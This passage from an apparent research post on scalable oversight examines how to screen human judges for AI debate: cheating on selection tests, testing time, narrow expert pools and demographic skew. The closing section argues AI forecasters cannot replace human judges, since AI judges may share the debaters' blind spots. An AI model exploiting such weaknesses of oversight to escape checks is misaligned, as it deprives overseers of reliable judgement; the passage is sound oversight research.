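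A small amount of cheating does a lot of harm when selection is strict. Suppose a thousand people apply for a hundred places, and fifty applicants of average ability have learned the answers. They all get top scores and take half the places. With a validity of .67, the average gain falls from 1.18 standard deviations to about 0.7. Supervised testing and fresh questions would help. Researchers have written software that generates large numbers of new matrix puzzles. Preparation is less of a concern if it teaches people something useful, as the Good Judgment Project's training did.

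Testing takes fairly little time. To fill twenty places with the top 10%, an organiser has to test two hundred people, which takes them 57 hours in total with the 17-minute set of tests and 343 hours with the full 103-minute set. Given the pilot study's validities of .61 and .70, the average gains are 1.07 and 1.23 standard deviations respectively. But the organiser could use the same 343 hours to give the short set to about 1,200 people and keep the best twenty, for a gain of about 1.5 standard deviations. The real gain would be lower because the tests are less informative about the highest scorers, but testing more people briefly is probably still better than testing fewer people at length, as long as applicants are easy to find.

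Screening helps less when a debate requires expertise that few people have. Twelve hundred people may apply to judge debates about short stories, but fewer than that in the whole world may be able to follow a debate about a particular branch of AI safety research. Choosing ten judges from fifteen qualified candidates gives a selection intensity of about 0.5, so even a validity of .67 produces a gain of only a third of a standard deviation.

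The pool can also be narrow in ways that have nothing to do with ability. The forecasters Mellers and colleagues studied were 83% men and 76% American citizens because of how the researchers recruited them, not because of the tests. But a strict cut-off on test scores can magnify a modest difference between groups. If half the applicants have degrees and score half a standard deviation higher on average than the rest, those with degrees will take about 71% of the places when the organiser keeps the top 10%.

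When a narrow pool judges a factual subclaim, the main danger is that its members share misconceptions. The caffeine example shows a second danger. When people have to decide whether a flaw is "clear" or a contract term is reasonable, there may be no fact to settle the question, so the standard depends on who is in the pool. An organiser could reduce both problems by taking the highest scorers from each of several countries and professions, though this would lower the average score.

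### AI forecasters as an alternative

Prover-estimator debate already has an AI system state the probabilities, so organisers may wonder whether they need people who are good at it. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best language models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison of the two, and the institute's trend line pointed to parity around the end of 2026. Models have improved so quickly that this result is too old to show how they compare now. Even if the models were clearly better, they wouldn't be suitable replacements for human judges, whose job is to check AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that AI systems with shared weights, training data and training methods may produce more closely correlated outputs than people do, so an AI judge could have the same blind spots as the debaters. An AI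 forecaster could be more useful as a second opinion. The organiser would then look into any subclaim where its probability was far from the human judges' answers.
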